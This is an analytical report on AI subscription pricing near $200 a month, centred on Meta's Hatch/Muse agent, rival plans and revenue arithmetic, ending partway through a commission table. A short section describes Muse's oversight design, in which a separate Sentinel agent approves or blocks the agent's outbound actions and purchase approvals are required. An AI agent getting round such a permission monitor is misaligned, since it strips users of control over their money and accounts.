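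The forecast did not include a starting cost, so we cannot use it to calculate what a token will cost Meta in late 2027. It also covers only one part of the formula, c. If cheaper tokens lead Meta to raise the allowance or users to set their agents longer jobs, u·A will grow while c falls. A tenfold gain in efficiency would leave the bill unchanged if people used ten times as many tokens.

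## Other AI plans near $200 and who buys them

When The Information reported Meta's $199.99 figure in June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the AI search company Perplexity were already selling plans to individuals for about $200 a month. Hatch would have cost about the same but offered something different, since most of those plans combine heavy use with access to a stronger model.

The table compares other AI plans near $200 in late 2026 with the plan Meta considered for Hatch. The details come mainly from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, and the price lists and help pages of Anthropic and Perplexity.

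| Plan and monthly price | Next plan down | Allowance | Extras missing from the $20 plan | Agent | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pro 200, $200 | Pro 100, $100 | More than Pro 100 (no multiple given) | GPT-6 Pro model, faster mode for one model | Yes, also at $20 | Wait, change model or buy credits |
| Claude Ultra, $200 | Max, $100 | Twice Max per week | Fable models without extra payment, $200 of API credits | Yes, also at $20 | Wait or use credits |
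| Google AI Ultra, $199.99 | Ultra 5x, $99.99 | Four times Ultra 5x | Gemini 4 Carbon in the Gemini app | Yes, also at $20 in the US | Wait or buy credits |
| Perplexity Max, $200 | Pro, $20 | 10,000 credits (Pro has no set amount) | Monthly credits, higher spending limits | Yes, also at $20 | Tasks pause until there are more credits |
| Hatch, up to $199.99 (considered) | Free, perhaps also Hatch Plus | Five to ten times free, for Hatch Plus | No better model reported | Yes, also free | Not reported |

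SuperGrok Heavy, a $300 plan from Elon Musk's company xAI, is left out because xAI replaced it. According to AI Toolbox's *Grok Pricing 2026* (2026), on 12 October the company announced a new set of plans, the X Subscription, and kept the old ones for existing subscribers. The new plans combine the Grok chatbot, the coding tool Cursor and the paid features of the social network X.

Google's top plan costs $199.99 a month, the same price Meta considered for Hatch. Meta may have copied it, but prices ending in 99 cents are common enough that the match could be a coincidence.

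### How much more use the money buys

Google's $199.99 plan provides 20 times the allowance of AI Pro, its $19.99 plan. The $99.99 plan provides five times the AI Pro allowance. Subscribers who use their full allowance therefore get about twice as much use per dollar from the $199.99 plan as from either cheaper plan.

Anthropic's Max plan costs $100 a month and provides five times the usage of Claude Pro, according to the company's *What is the Max plan?*. Ultra costs $200 and provides ten times Pro's weekly usage. If Pro still costs $20, as it did when Max launched, Anthropic gives no discount for buying a larger plan, since Max and Ultra cost the same as Pro for the same amount of usage.

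Ultra was called Max 20x until 30 October, when Anthropic renamed it without changing the price or the weekly allowance, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The weekly allowance must therefore have been ten times Pro's before the change too, and "20x" probably described only a separate limit on use within any five hours.

Anthropic dropped that five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts on the same day. 林 (2026) explains in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* that Anthropic verifies accounts automatically, using signs such as payment records. Subscribers can now use up a week's allowance in a few long sessions. Anthropic's maximum monthly cost per subscriber stays the same, but more subscribers will probably come close to it.

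OpenAI does not currently say how many times as much use its $200 plan, Pro 200, allows as its $20 Plus plan. When it introduced Pro 100 in April, it promised five times as much use of its coding agent, Codex, as on Plus, according to a post reproduced in Business Today's *OpenAI introduces new ChatGPT Pro plan* (2026). By late November, it had doubled the Codex allowance on Pro 100 and left the Plus allowance unchanged. Pro 100 should therefore provide about ten times as much Codex use as Plus, and Pro 200 more than that. This assumes that OpenAI made no other changes in between, which is doubtful given how often it adjusted its limits in 2026.

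Google's prices also give a rough idea of what Hatch Plus might have cost. AI Pro gives four times the free allowance for $19.99, and the $99.99 plan gives 20 times, so both cost about $5 per free allowance. At that rate, Hatch Plus, which reportedly offered five to ten times the free allowance, would cost $25 to $50. This is another reason to suspect that Hatch Plus and the $199.99 plan were separate, unless Meta meant to give free users far more than Google does.

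### Better models at $100, more capacity at $200

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve a better model, or easier access to one, for people who pay about $100. ChatGPT subscribers need Pro 100 or a higher plan to get GPT-6 Pro and larger context windows, according to Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro* (2026). Claude Pro subscribers must buy usage credits to run Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, while Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly limits on it. Google adds Gemini 4 Carbon to the Gemini app at $99.99, although AI Pro subscribers can use that model through Google Search.

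AI plans near $200 differ from those near $100 mainly in capacity. Claude Ultra has the same models as Max, with twice the weekly use. Google's $199.99 plan has the same main models as its $99.99 plan, although in June Google reserved Project Genie, a prototype that generates worlds for users to explore, for the more expensive plan. Perplexity has no $100 plan, but its $200 plan also offers mostly capacity, in the form of credits.

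OpenAI's Pro 200 adds a faster mode, called Ultrafast, for one model in Codex. For two other models, Ultrafast requires the $500 plan and uses eight times as much of the allowance as the standard mode for the same work.

SuperGrok Heavy was the clearest example of a plan that sold a better model. When it launched in July 2025, Simon Willison reported that the $300 plan included Grok 4 Heavy, while the $30 plan had the ordinary Grok 4. xAI's new plans put more emphasis on the amount of usage. Each has a weekly usage pool, and the largest plan provides 50 times as much usage as the Plus plan.

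Claude Ultra also includes $200 a month in API credits, which pay for using Anthropic's models in the subscriber's own programs. The credits offset the full price of the plan for a programmer who would have spent that much anyway, but they have no value to someone who only wants help with tasks like booking a dentist appointment.

Hatch's $199.99 plan, as reported in June, would have offered more usage but not a better model, which makes it harder to sell than the ChatGPT and Claude plans. Subscribers to those services can pay $100 to use a model more freely, then pay for more if they keep reaching the limit. Hatch users would already have had the agent for free, so only those who kept running out of usage would have had much reason to pay.

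### Personal agents moved to cheaper plans

Google's Gemini Spark is probably the closest rival to Hatch. It works on tasks around the clock, using a person's connected apps, their location and the websites where they are signed in. A related feature, auto browse, lets Chrome book restaurants, schedule appointments and add items to a shopping cart. Meta's employees were testing nearly the same tasks in August.

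In May, Google (2026) announced its Spark agent for AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, who paid at least $100 a month. About two months later, it began extending Spark to the $20 AI Pro plan (Mehrotra, *Gemini Spark is no longer restricted to Google’s priciest Ultra tier*, 24 July 2026).

Perplexity had already done the same with its own agent, Computer. Only Max subscribers could use it at first, but Perplexity then opened it to all Pro subscribers, according to a 13 March changelog quoted in karozieminski (2026). Max subscribers kept their monthly credits and higher spending limits.

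These moves made $199.99 harder to charge. In early June, an American who wanted Google's agent had to spend at least $100 a month. By the time The Information reported in August that Hatch was weeks away, that person could get it for $20. Google now includes some use of auto browse in its $4.99 plan, and Claude Pro subscribers can hand off tasks and schedule them. The moves do not prove that few people would pay $100 or more for a personal agent, because companies often try out a new feature on a small group of their best customers before offering it widely, and Google described Spark as a beta.

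Google may be able to keep its agent cheap for a long time. PYMNTS pointed out in May that Google and Meta own the computers their assistants run on. Neither has to pay another company's profit margin, so both could afford a price war with each other over consumer agents.

### What happens at the limit

Heavy users of the rival plans can end up paying more than $200. OpenAI sells credits that let subscribers keep using some features, including Codex and ChatGPT Work, after they have used up their allowance. Google also sells credits and deducts them at standard developer prices in Antigravity, its programming tool. Anthropic's subscribers can also turn on usage credits.

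Subscribers who run out of usage and do not want to pay can wait for their allowance to reset. Google refreshes it every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit. In May, Google promised to switch people who had used up their allowance for its biggest models to smaller ones. ChatGPT subscribers can switch models themselves while they wait for a reset.

Perplexity comes closest to charging by use. When a subscriber's credits run out, active tasks pause until more are available, according to Perplexity's *What is Computer?*. Subscribers can have Perplexity buy credits automatically whenever the balance falls below 500, and they can cap their monthly spending. Perplexity's help page on credits lists typical credit ranges for four sizes of task, which readers can use to estimate how far the 10,000 monthly credits go.

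| Size of task | Credits each | Tasks a month | Cost each if $200 buys only credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100–350 | 28–100 | $2–$7 |
| Complex | 350–950 | 10–28 | $7–$19 |
| Heavy | 875–2,275 | 4–11 | $17.50–$45.50 |
| Mega | 2,400–9,800 | 1–4 | $48–$196 |

Max has other benefits, so the last column somewhat overstates the cost of each task. Even so, a subscriber who spent the allowance evenly could run only one to three light tasks a day, such as summarizing an earnings call. Just one of the largest projects could use nearly the whole month's credits.

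A plan's price divided by its allowance is very different from the cost of running the agent. The thirty-step job in the previous section cost about 47 cents at Meta's developer prices. If Hatch had worked like Computer, an errand that cost Meta well under a dollar might have used several dollars' worth of a subscriber's allowance.

Bai and colleagues expected agents to push companies towards charging by usage, and these plans now partly do. The $200 is closer to a minimum payment that includes a lot of usage than to a fixed price for all usage.

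### How $200 became a common price

OpenAI introduced the $200 monthly price in December 2024 with ChatGPT Pro, which offered unlimited use of the Pro version of its o1 model. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds $200 premium subscription for heavy Claude users* describes the plan as a first step towards pricing by use, because the model needed more computing power for complex work such as programming and legal analysis.

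In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was losing money on the subscriptions because people were using them more than expected. In the margin formula, heavy use means a high u, and an unlimited plan has no allowance to limit it.

Anthropic adopted the same price in April 2025 but limited usage from the start. Its Max plan cost $100 for five times the usage of the $20 Pro plan or $200 for 20 times, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic just launched a $200 version of Claude AI*. In July, Perplexity launched its own Max plan at $200 with unlimited use of Labs, a tool for making spreadsheets, presentations and web applications, according to Engadget's *Perplexity joins Anthropic and OpenAI in offering a $200 per month subscription*.

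xAI priced SuperGrok Heavy higher that same month, at $300. Google charged $250 for its top plan until May 2026, when it cut the price to $200 without changing the allowance.

The plans became less generous in other ways. Anthropic added weekly limits in August 2025, and Perplexity later attached its credits to Max. Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* reports that Perplexity also cut its $20 plan from unlimited searches to 200 a day, with 20 longer research queries a month, which pushed heavy users towards Max. OpenAI still advertises some unlimited access on Pro, but limits weekly messages to GPT-6 Pro.

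Companies also added plans priced between $20 and $200. Heavy users, especially developers, had asked OpenAI for one because $200 was too much for most people, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users*. OpenAI introduced its $100 plan in April 2026, and Google followed in May. Anthropic had offered one for a year by then.

OpenAI had trouble explaining the usage limits of its $100 and $200 plans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI employee tries to explain usage limits*, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the $100 plan allowed at least ten times as much use as Plus, and the $200 plan at least 20 times. Both figures included a temporary doubling that would end on 31 May. The $200 plan had included that extra use since February, but OpenAI had never clearly documented it.

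In September, OpenAI stopped selling the $200 plan to new customers. It reopened sales on September 29 with a lower allowance for Codex and ChatGPT Work, Dupple reports, and told existing subscribers that it would reduce theirs too. By late November, it had canceled the planned cut and doubled the lower allowance so that everyone on the plan got the same amount.

The price stayed at $200 through all of this, so it is a poor guide to what subscribers get. Meta's planners could have taken the figure from other AI plans in June without working out what Hatch would provide for it. By then, customers were used to top plans costing $200, and companies had shown they could change the allowance later.

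### Who pays about $200 a month

There is no reliable public count of the people who pay about $200 a month for AI. OpenAI announced in April that Codex had 3 million weekly users, Business Today reported, but that total includes people on cheaper plans.

Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Perplexity's annualized revenue reached $500 million in April 2026, after growing by 50% in March, when Computer arrived. If so, the March increase was at most about $167 million in annualized revenue, or $14 million a month, which is equivalent to about 70,000 Max subscriptions at $200 a month.

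The true number of new Max subscribers was probably much lower. Perplexity opened Computer to its $20 subscribers partway through March, and it also sells extra credits and business plans. Sacra attributes the jump in revenue to Computer, but that doesn't show how much of the increase came from Max subscribers.

The companies' descriptions of their plans indicate whom they had in mind. OpenAI presented its $100 plan as best for "longer, high-effort Codex sessions". An older version of its help page *What is ChatGPT Pro?* describes Pro as a plan for people who rely on AI for "high-stakes, complex work". Google aimed its $100 plan at developers, technical leads, knowledge workers and "advanced creators".

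Scott White, a product executive at Anthropic, said the company created its Max plan for people who had built Claude into their professional work and kept reaching the limits, according to *Anthropic launches a $200 per month tier for ‘power users’*. Perplexity's example tasks for Computer are also office work, including a report comparing competitors' prices and a pitch deck with an estimate of the market's size.

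This evidence comes from companies that want to sell to professionals, so it is weaker than a survey of subscribers would be. Two facts support it, though. Neowin reports that developers asked OpenAI for a cheaper Pro plan, which suggests that many of the people considering paying $200 were programmers. The companies have also kept adding benefits useful mainly at work, such as Anthropic's API credits and xAI's inclusion of Cursor.

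Google's $199.99 plan is a partial exception because it includes YouTube Premium for a family, at least 20 terabytes of storage and a home security service that keeps video around the clock. A household might buy the plan partly for those services and treat the AI as an extra. If that is common, Google's sales would be weak evidence of how much people will pay for an agent on its own.

Buyers of existing plans near $200 seem to be mainly programmers and other professionals, though nobody outside the companies knows what share they make up. Many of them can charge the plan to an employer or a business, which makes $200 feel less like personal spending.

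### Is the market "exactly zero"?

Jeremiah Dillon, a product marketer who had worked at Stripe, Google, Amazon, Salesforce and MuleSoft, responded to the Hatch price by writing on X that the market for a consumer version of OpenClaw at $199.99 a month was "exactly zero", The Next Web reported. He offered no data. He also suggested that $199.99 might be an Anthropic bill, and added that The Information is usually right, so there had to be a reason that outsiders could not see.

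Taken literally, "exactly zero" is almost certainly wrong, because some OpenClaw users were already spending more than $200 a month on models, including the one whose bill came to $500 in a week. Sacra describes Perplexity Computer as following OpenClaw's example while working "directly out of the box", which is roughly what Meta wanted from Hatch. Computer was at first available only on the $200 Max plan, and some people bought the plan to get it, unless all of the first users already had Max for other reasons.

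Those examples are not very close to what Meta planned. Perplexity sells its agent for research and business documents, and someone who runs up a $500 bill on OpenClaw is probably a hobbyist or is using it for work. Hatch was meant for dinner reservations, presents and dog sitters. The Decoder compared Hatch's price with the $100 to $200 that OpenAI and Anthropic charge, but that does not show that the same customers would want all three products.

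A more careful form of Dillon's objection, that hardly anyone would pay $199.99 for help with household errands, is persuasive because Hatch also has a free version. For someone who values spare time at $25 an hour, the top plan is worth buying only if it saves eight hours a month more than the free version does. A consultant who charges $100 an hour needs to save only two extra hours, and has more work to give the agent.

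Most households would struggle to find eight more hours of errands that software can do. Booking a table takes a few minutes by hand, and a family might do it twice a month. Hatch could also save less time than it seems to, because it was supposed to ask for approval before it paid for or booked anything. Extra capacity doesn't reduce the time a person spends checking the agent's choices.

Some consumers do have tasks that need constant attention. A person looking for a flat in an expensive city might want the agent to check new listings every few minutes for two months. Someone who resells clothes online might use it to watch prices and answer buyers, although that is closer to a small business than to a household errand. They could get $200 worth of use from Hatch, but many would need it for only a month or two. They could also have tried $20 agents from Google and Perplexity first.

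Hatch could also build software tools, a simpler version of what people do with Codex and Claude Code, and this might have attracted a different group. Someone who built many tools could easily use up a free allowance. But serious programmers could already get Codex and Claude Code, with stronger models, at the same price, and someone who wanted only a fitness tracker would have little reason to keep building tools.

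Meta might not have needed many buyers. If one in 10,000 of Instagram's 2 billion daily users had subscribed, Meta would have had 200,000 subscribers and about $480 million a year, close to Sacra's estimate of Perplexity's annualized revenue in April. Reaching that many subscribers at that rate would have required a worldwide launch, but Meta was planning to start in the United States, where the same share of users would have brought in far less.

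## What Meta charged when the agent launched

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Meta launched its agent in the United States under the name Muse, with a free plan and two paid ones. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists Power at $20 a month and Maximum (which some outlets shorten to Max) at $100 a month. Users must be at least 18 and can use the agent in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp.

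*Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch post, doesn't include a price. Meta describes the agent as "free for most of what people need" and mentions subscriptions for people who want to do more, but doesn't specify how much more they would get. Axios and other outlets reported the prices.

### The agent and its safeguards

Muse does most of what the August memo had described, using a browser, a file system and a terminal on its own virtual machine. Meta's examples, such as selling a car for more money and negotiating a lower bill, are more ambitious than the memo's dog sitter example. Muse also makes unprompted suggestions and can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

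A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but separately from Muse, and Muse can't send anything to the internet without its approval. Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or asks the user, depending on the permissions the user has set. A user might let Muse read email but not send it, or grant access for only one purchase or a limited time.

As promised in the memo, Muse asks for approval before purchases and other sensitive steps. Meta executives told Axios that constant requests can lead people to approve everything without thinking, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorized them.

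Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number, which hides the user's real card details from the shop, and it covers eligible purchases against loss and damage. Muse can also log in with stored passwords without seeing them, and users can check a full record of its actions.

Meta presents these protections as part of Muse itself, so free users seem to get the same ones as people who pay $100. Meta says it keeps conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems, but The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that this is a policy Meta could revoke. At launch, Meta was planning a version for later in the year that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds.

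Sentinel also cannot make other companies accept the agent. Axios reported that the restaurant booking service Resy had warned it would delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, so someone could lose a Resy account even after setting every permission correctly.

### What the paid plans add

Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute*, by a reporter who tried the agent, describes the free allowance simply as "a lot". The launch post lists no allowances for the paid plans.

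According to Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped*, Power provides 500 million tokens a week and Maximum 3 billion, though the newspaper warned that nobody had independently confirmed those limits. The table converts these limits into thirty-step jobs like the dentist search, assuming that Meta counts cached input.

| Plan | Monthly price | Tokens a week | Compared with free | Thirty-step jobs a week |
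|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 100 million | 1 | 52 |
| Power | $20 | 500 million | 5 times | 260 |
| Maximum | $100 | 3 billion | 30 times | 1,560 |

A subscriber would have to start one of these jobs every six and a half minutes, day and night, to use up the Maximum allowance. Longer jobs would use it faster, but household errands seem very unlikely to use it up.

Power's allowance is five times the free one, matching the low end of the range reported for Hatch Plus in June. This makes it more likely that Hatch Plus was the cheaper paid plan and that the $199.99 plan was a separate, larger one. If so, Hatch Plus probably became Power. The limits at launch were weekly, rather than daily and monthly as reported earlier.

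Maximum costs five times as much as Power and provides six times the tokens, so heavy users pay slightly less per token. Anthropic offers no such discount for the same step up.

Maximum is cheap compared with what Meta charges developers. They would pay about $117 for its monthly token allowance at the contributor prices and about $3,100 at the standard ones. Meta would lose money on anyone who used the full allowance, unless its own costs are lower than even the contributor prices. It must expect most subscribers to use far less.

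### Meta One and Muse Code

In May, Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, told Bloomberg that the company planned to sell access to AI agents alongside its other subscriptions, The Next Web reported. Meta then started selling Muse through its own plans, separate from the Meta One subscriptions, which cover Meta's social apps, chatbot and tools for creators and businesses.

Besides its two chatbot plans, Meta announced two plans for creators and businesses in May, at $14.99 and $49.99, as Tolomia reported in *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* (2026). Meta first called the cheaper chatbot plan Plus but has apparently renamed it Core, since EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* uses that name for a plan at the same price.

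Meta launched the full range on 15 September. It had more than 50 features, according to The News International's *Meta launches new subscription with enhanced AI features and premium tools* (2026). Bell reported in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (2026) that prices ran from $2.99 to $499 a month.

| Plan | Monthly price | Intended for | Main benefits |
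|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | WhatsApp users | Themes, ringtones, stickers |
| Meta One Core | $7.99 | Users of Meta's apps and chatbot | More AI images and video, extras in three apps |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | Heavier users of the same AI features | A larger AI allowance |
| Meta One Essential | $14.99 in May | Creators and businesses | Verified badge, 3 TB of storage |
| Meta One Advanced | $49.99 in May | Creators and businesses | Help with being found in search, 6 TB |
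| Meta One Expert | Unclear | Creators and businesses | More human support, 15 TB |
| Meta One Max | Probably $499 | Creators and businesses | Unlimited human support, 30 TB |
| Muse Code | From $5 | Programmers | Coding agent |
| Muse Power | $20 | Users of the personal agent | Five times the free allowance (unconfirmed) |
| Muse Maximum | $100 | Heavy users of the personal agent | Thirty times the free allowance (unconfirmed) |

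*This is everything the Meta One subscriptions will offer* (Diaz, 2026) also lists AI power users as one of three kinds of Meta One customer, next to everyday users and creators or businesses. *Meta introduces ‘Meta One’ unified subscription model across apps* (The New Indian Express, 2026) connects the range with demand for more computing capacity for "generative media", meaning AI-made images and video. Premium is the personal plan that best fits this demand. Meta's help page for Premium does not mention Muse, although "AI power users" sounds like a description of people who would pay for Muse.

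The $499 plan is almost certainly Meta One Max, the largest in the range. Meta's list of plans omits prices, but it shows that Max is for people who run a business or have a large audience on Meta's apps. Subscribers can share access to an Instagram account with up to 30 other people, contact human support as often as they need and book a call with a content adviser every six months. They also get the largest allowance for AI images and video, and for an agent that answers their customers on WhatsApp. Muse, the personal agent, does not appear in any of the listed plans.

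Meta One Expert is the only plan that might cost about $200. It comes between Advanced and Max, so its price is probably between $49.99 and $499. Even at exactly $199.99, it would not be the plan The Information described, because it provides storage, support and publishing tools for creators and businesses.

Anyone who wants both Muse Power and Meta One Premium apparently has to buy them separately, for about $40 a month. Their allowances also work differently. Under Meta's published rules for Meta One, a subscriber's linked profiles share one monthly AI allowance, and any unused part expires at the end of the billing cycle.

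Muse Code, Meta's agent for programmers, has separate plans. In early August its users paid by the token, at the prices listed in MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026). On 31 August, eight days before the Muse launch, Meta added monthly subscriptions, as Newsquawk's *Meta (META) launches monthly paid subscription plans for Muse code* reported. The cheapest costs $5.

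### Changes since the launch

Meta expanded Muse to Canada on 18 September, and by 10 November the agent was also available in Japan and Singapore, Free Press Journal reported. In the United States, Power still cost $20 and Maximum $100.

Meta may launch the agent in India next. The Hindu found prices of 1,799 rupees for Power and 8,999 rupees for Maximum, about 5% below the converted US prices. Meta had not confirmed those prices or a launch date, and people in India could only join a waiting list. If the prices are right, Meta is planning almost no discount for India, where incomes are far lower than in the United States.

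On 12 October, Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) describes Muse Wonder as a model for the personal agent and links its release to Meta's efforts to earn more from subscriptions. It is unclear whether subscribers get better access to either model than free users. If they do, Muse has moved closer to the rival plans that charge for a better model as well as more use.

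A month later, Meta added a feature for paying subscribers only. Muse can now phone American businesses for them to book a table, make an appointment or wait on hold, as Bell reported in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). Meta had been testing this on a small scale since September. It now comes with any paid plan, starting at $20 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*.

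For most people, phone calls are a better reason to subscribe than a larger allowance, because few will ever need 500 million tokens a week and many hate waiting on hold. Muse can also call a restaurant that bans automated agents from its booking service, and book a table if the restaurant is willing to talk to an agent by phone.

Canadians can't use the calling feature even if they pay for Muse, as Qureshi pointed out in *Meta’s Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (2026). Because Power includes calls, the feature is no reason to spend $100 instead of $20.

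### Why the top plan cost $100

Meta has not said why it charged half of the reported $199.99, a price it had never confirmed it was considering. Any explanation has to be inferred from the timing and from Meta's other prices.

Cheaper models are one possibility. In May, Hatch was running on Claude, and planners setting prices around then could not be sure that Meta's own models would be good enough to replace it. By July they had better evidence. On MCP Atlas, a test of multi-step software tool use, Muse Spark 1.1 passed 88.1% of tasks and Claude Fable 5 83.3%, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. American Companies reported that Zuckerberg told Bloomberg Muse Spark cost about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for similar models.

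The cost of a job probably fell again just before the launch. Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September at the same price as version 1.2, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). In Meta's internal tests, it used about 25% fewer tokens, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*. If that also held for personal errands, each one would have cost roughly a quarter less.

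Lower costs made it easier for Meta to offer a $100 plan, but Meta could have kept the higher price and taken the profit. Meta had also already planned to move Hatch to its own models before the launch, so it may have allowed for the savings when it considered charging $199.99.

Meta's wish for a very large audience could have been a reason to pass the savings on. The company wrote that it built Muse "to work for billions of people". Gizmodo also recalled that critics had accused Meta of building too many data centres. If Meta did have spare computing power, giving some of it away would have been a fairly cheap way to attract users.

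This explains the generous free plan much better than it explains the price of Maximum, because people who never intend to pay aren't affected by whether the top plan costs $100 or $200. A lower top price might still have helped Muse's reputation a little, after three months of headlines about a $200 agent.

Competition probably mattered more, mainly because Google decided in late July to offer its agent for $20. After that, Meta could hardly avoid offering a $20 plan for Muse, and a top plan at ten times that price would have needed a strong justification. Rivals' $100 plans were probably a smaller factor, since they were already on sale by June and Meta's planners could have known about them when they considered $199.99.

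If the reported allowances are right, a higher usage limit alone would not have justified a $199.99 plan. Maximum already allows more than almost anyone could use on personal errands. A $199.99 plan at the same rate would have included 6 billion tokens a week, enough for a thirty-step job about every three minutes. Meta could have given people a reason to buy it by cutting the $100 plan's allowance, but that would have made Muse look less generous while Meta was trying to attract users.

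Meta could also be holding back a $200 plan until it has more to include in it. It is evidently willing to charge high prices, since Meta One goes up to $499. The Next Web suggested that even the $100 plan might be aimed at a narrow group, so Meta might well wait to see who buys it before adding a more expensive one.

There is little sign of such a plan so far. The release of Muse Wonder Full was an obvious opportunity to introduce one, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use stronger models to sell their more expensive subscriptions. Four weeks later, Free Press Journal still listed only Power and Maximum. When Meta reserved phone calls for subscribers in November, it gave them to everyone paying $20 rather than saving them for a more expensive plan.

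## How Meta means to earn money from agents

Four weeks before it launched Muse, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. In it, Zuckerberg described a plan in which most people would use a free agent and those who wanted more computing power would pay for it. On Meta's 21 October earnings call, he told analysts that businesses would also pay Meta a fee when Muse helped them make a sale.

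### An auction for computing

The essay promises free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for anyone who wants more. Zuckerberg expected the auction to give each buyer the lowest possible price and to direct Meta's computers to whatever people valued most.

That passage doesn't explain how people would bid. In one common design, the highest bidders win and all pay the highest losing bid. Suppose Meta has room for three more jobs one evening, and five people bid $5, $4, $2, $1 and 50 cents. The top three bidders get their jobs done and pay $1 each. At three in the morning, with room for all five jobs, the price might be close to zero.

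People whose tasks could wait would save money, and Meta would earn something from chips that might otherwise stand idle. But nobody would know their monthly bill in advance, and knowing it is one of the main attractions of a subscription.

A blog post with the same title as the essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, calls the pricing model "the tell" and disputes that auctions serve whatever people collectively find most valuable. The objection is sound, because a bid reflects income as well as need. A consultant might pay $5 to have slides tidied up, while a student can offer only 50 cents for help before an exam. The free version reduces this problem, since the student would have to bid only after using up a free allowance.

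Meta launched Muse with fixed monthly prices instead. If the allowances are as large as reported, few users would have had much reason to bid for more.

### The first six weeks

By about 1 October, more than 3 million people were prompting Muse each week. Three weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, use the agent on a given day. They use it mostly for shopping, and their average purchase is above $200, according to a report on the October call (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

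Zuckerberg told analysts that this was more than twice the level at which Threads, Meta's text-based social network, started. He may have meant the share of people who came back each day. He can't have meant the number of accounts, because Threads had 100 million within a week of its 2023 launch.

Shopping grew so quickly that Meta had to ask Stripe, which handles the agent's payments, to raise credit limits in the first week. Zuckerberg said the volumes were higher than anyone had expected, but those expectations may have been cautious, and he did not say how far Stripe raised the limits.

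A few large orders can also raise the average well above what most people spend. If nine people each place a $60 grocery order and one person places a $1,500 order for flights, the average order is $204. To work out how much money passes through Muse, you would need the number of orders as well as the average.

Three days after the launch, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that most consumers do not trust AI to spend their money. The October figures don't contradict this, because ten million accounts equal less than 3% of the population of the United States and Canada, and the people who try a shopping agent in its first weeks are probably the least worried about it.

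### What subscriptions could bring in

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Everything else Meta sells, including smart glasses and all its subscriptions, brought in the remaining $1.54 billion. Muse was on sale for only the last 23 days of the quarter, so these results include very little of its revenue.

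A subscriber at $199.99 a month pays about $600 a quarter. Meta would need about 1.1 million subscribers to bring in $646 million, or one percent of the quarter's revenue.

The table repeats the calculation for the two plans Meta sells. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, was minus $2.12 billion in the quarter, and the last column shows how many subscribers would make up that shortfall. Neither column deducts app-store fees or the cost of running the agent, so Meta would need more subscribers than the table shows.

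| Plan | Monthly price | Subscribers for 1% of revenue | Subscribers to offset negative free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Hatch plan (considered) | $199.99 | 1.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Muse Maximum | $100 | 2.2 million | 7.1 million |
| Muse Power | $20 | 10.8 million | 35 million |

At $20, Meta would need more subscribers than Muse had accounts in October. At $100, it would need about one in five accounts to subscribe, and at $199.99, about one in nine. All three shares are implausibly high for an agent with such a generous free plan.

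If 3% of the 10 million account holders paid for Power, Meta would receive $18 million a quarter, or about 0.03% of its revenue. The 3% is an assumption, but even if 30% paid, Meta would receive less than a third of 1% of its revenue from them.

Even a much larger subscription business, on the scale of Meta One, would add little to Meta's revenue. If all 15 million of Meta One's subscriptions and trials in September had been paid subscriptions at $7.99 a month, they would have brought in about $360 million a quarter, or 0.6% of revenue.

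In October, Zuckerberg added more advanced models to the subscription offer, according to Osmonbekov, so people would pay for those as well as for the extra use reported in June. A stronger model would give people who never reach the free limit a reason to pay, but it would also cost Meta more to run.

### A commission on each sale

A commission could bring in money from the much larger group of people who will never subscribe. Shops that advertise on Instagram usually pay when people see or click an ad, even if nobody buys. With a commission, the shop pays only after a sale, so Meta takes on the risk that its agent spends a long time comparing products for someone who buys nothing.

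At an assumed commission of 5%, Meta would earn $10 on a $200 order. Two such orders a month would bring in as much as a Power subscription. Matching a Maximum subscription would take ten orders a month, and matching the $199.99 plan would take 20, or $4,000 of shopping.

The results in the table depend heavily on the rate, and all three rates are assumptions. The last column divides the orders evenly among 10 million accounts.

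| Assumed commission | Meta's income from a $200 order | Orders a quarter for 1% of revenue | Orders per account each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4 | 162 million | 5.4 |
| 5% | $10 | 65 million | 2.2 |
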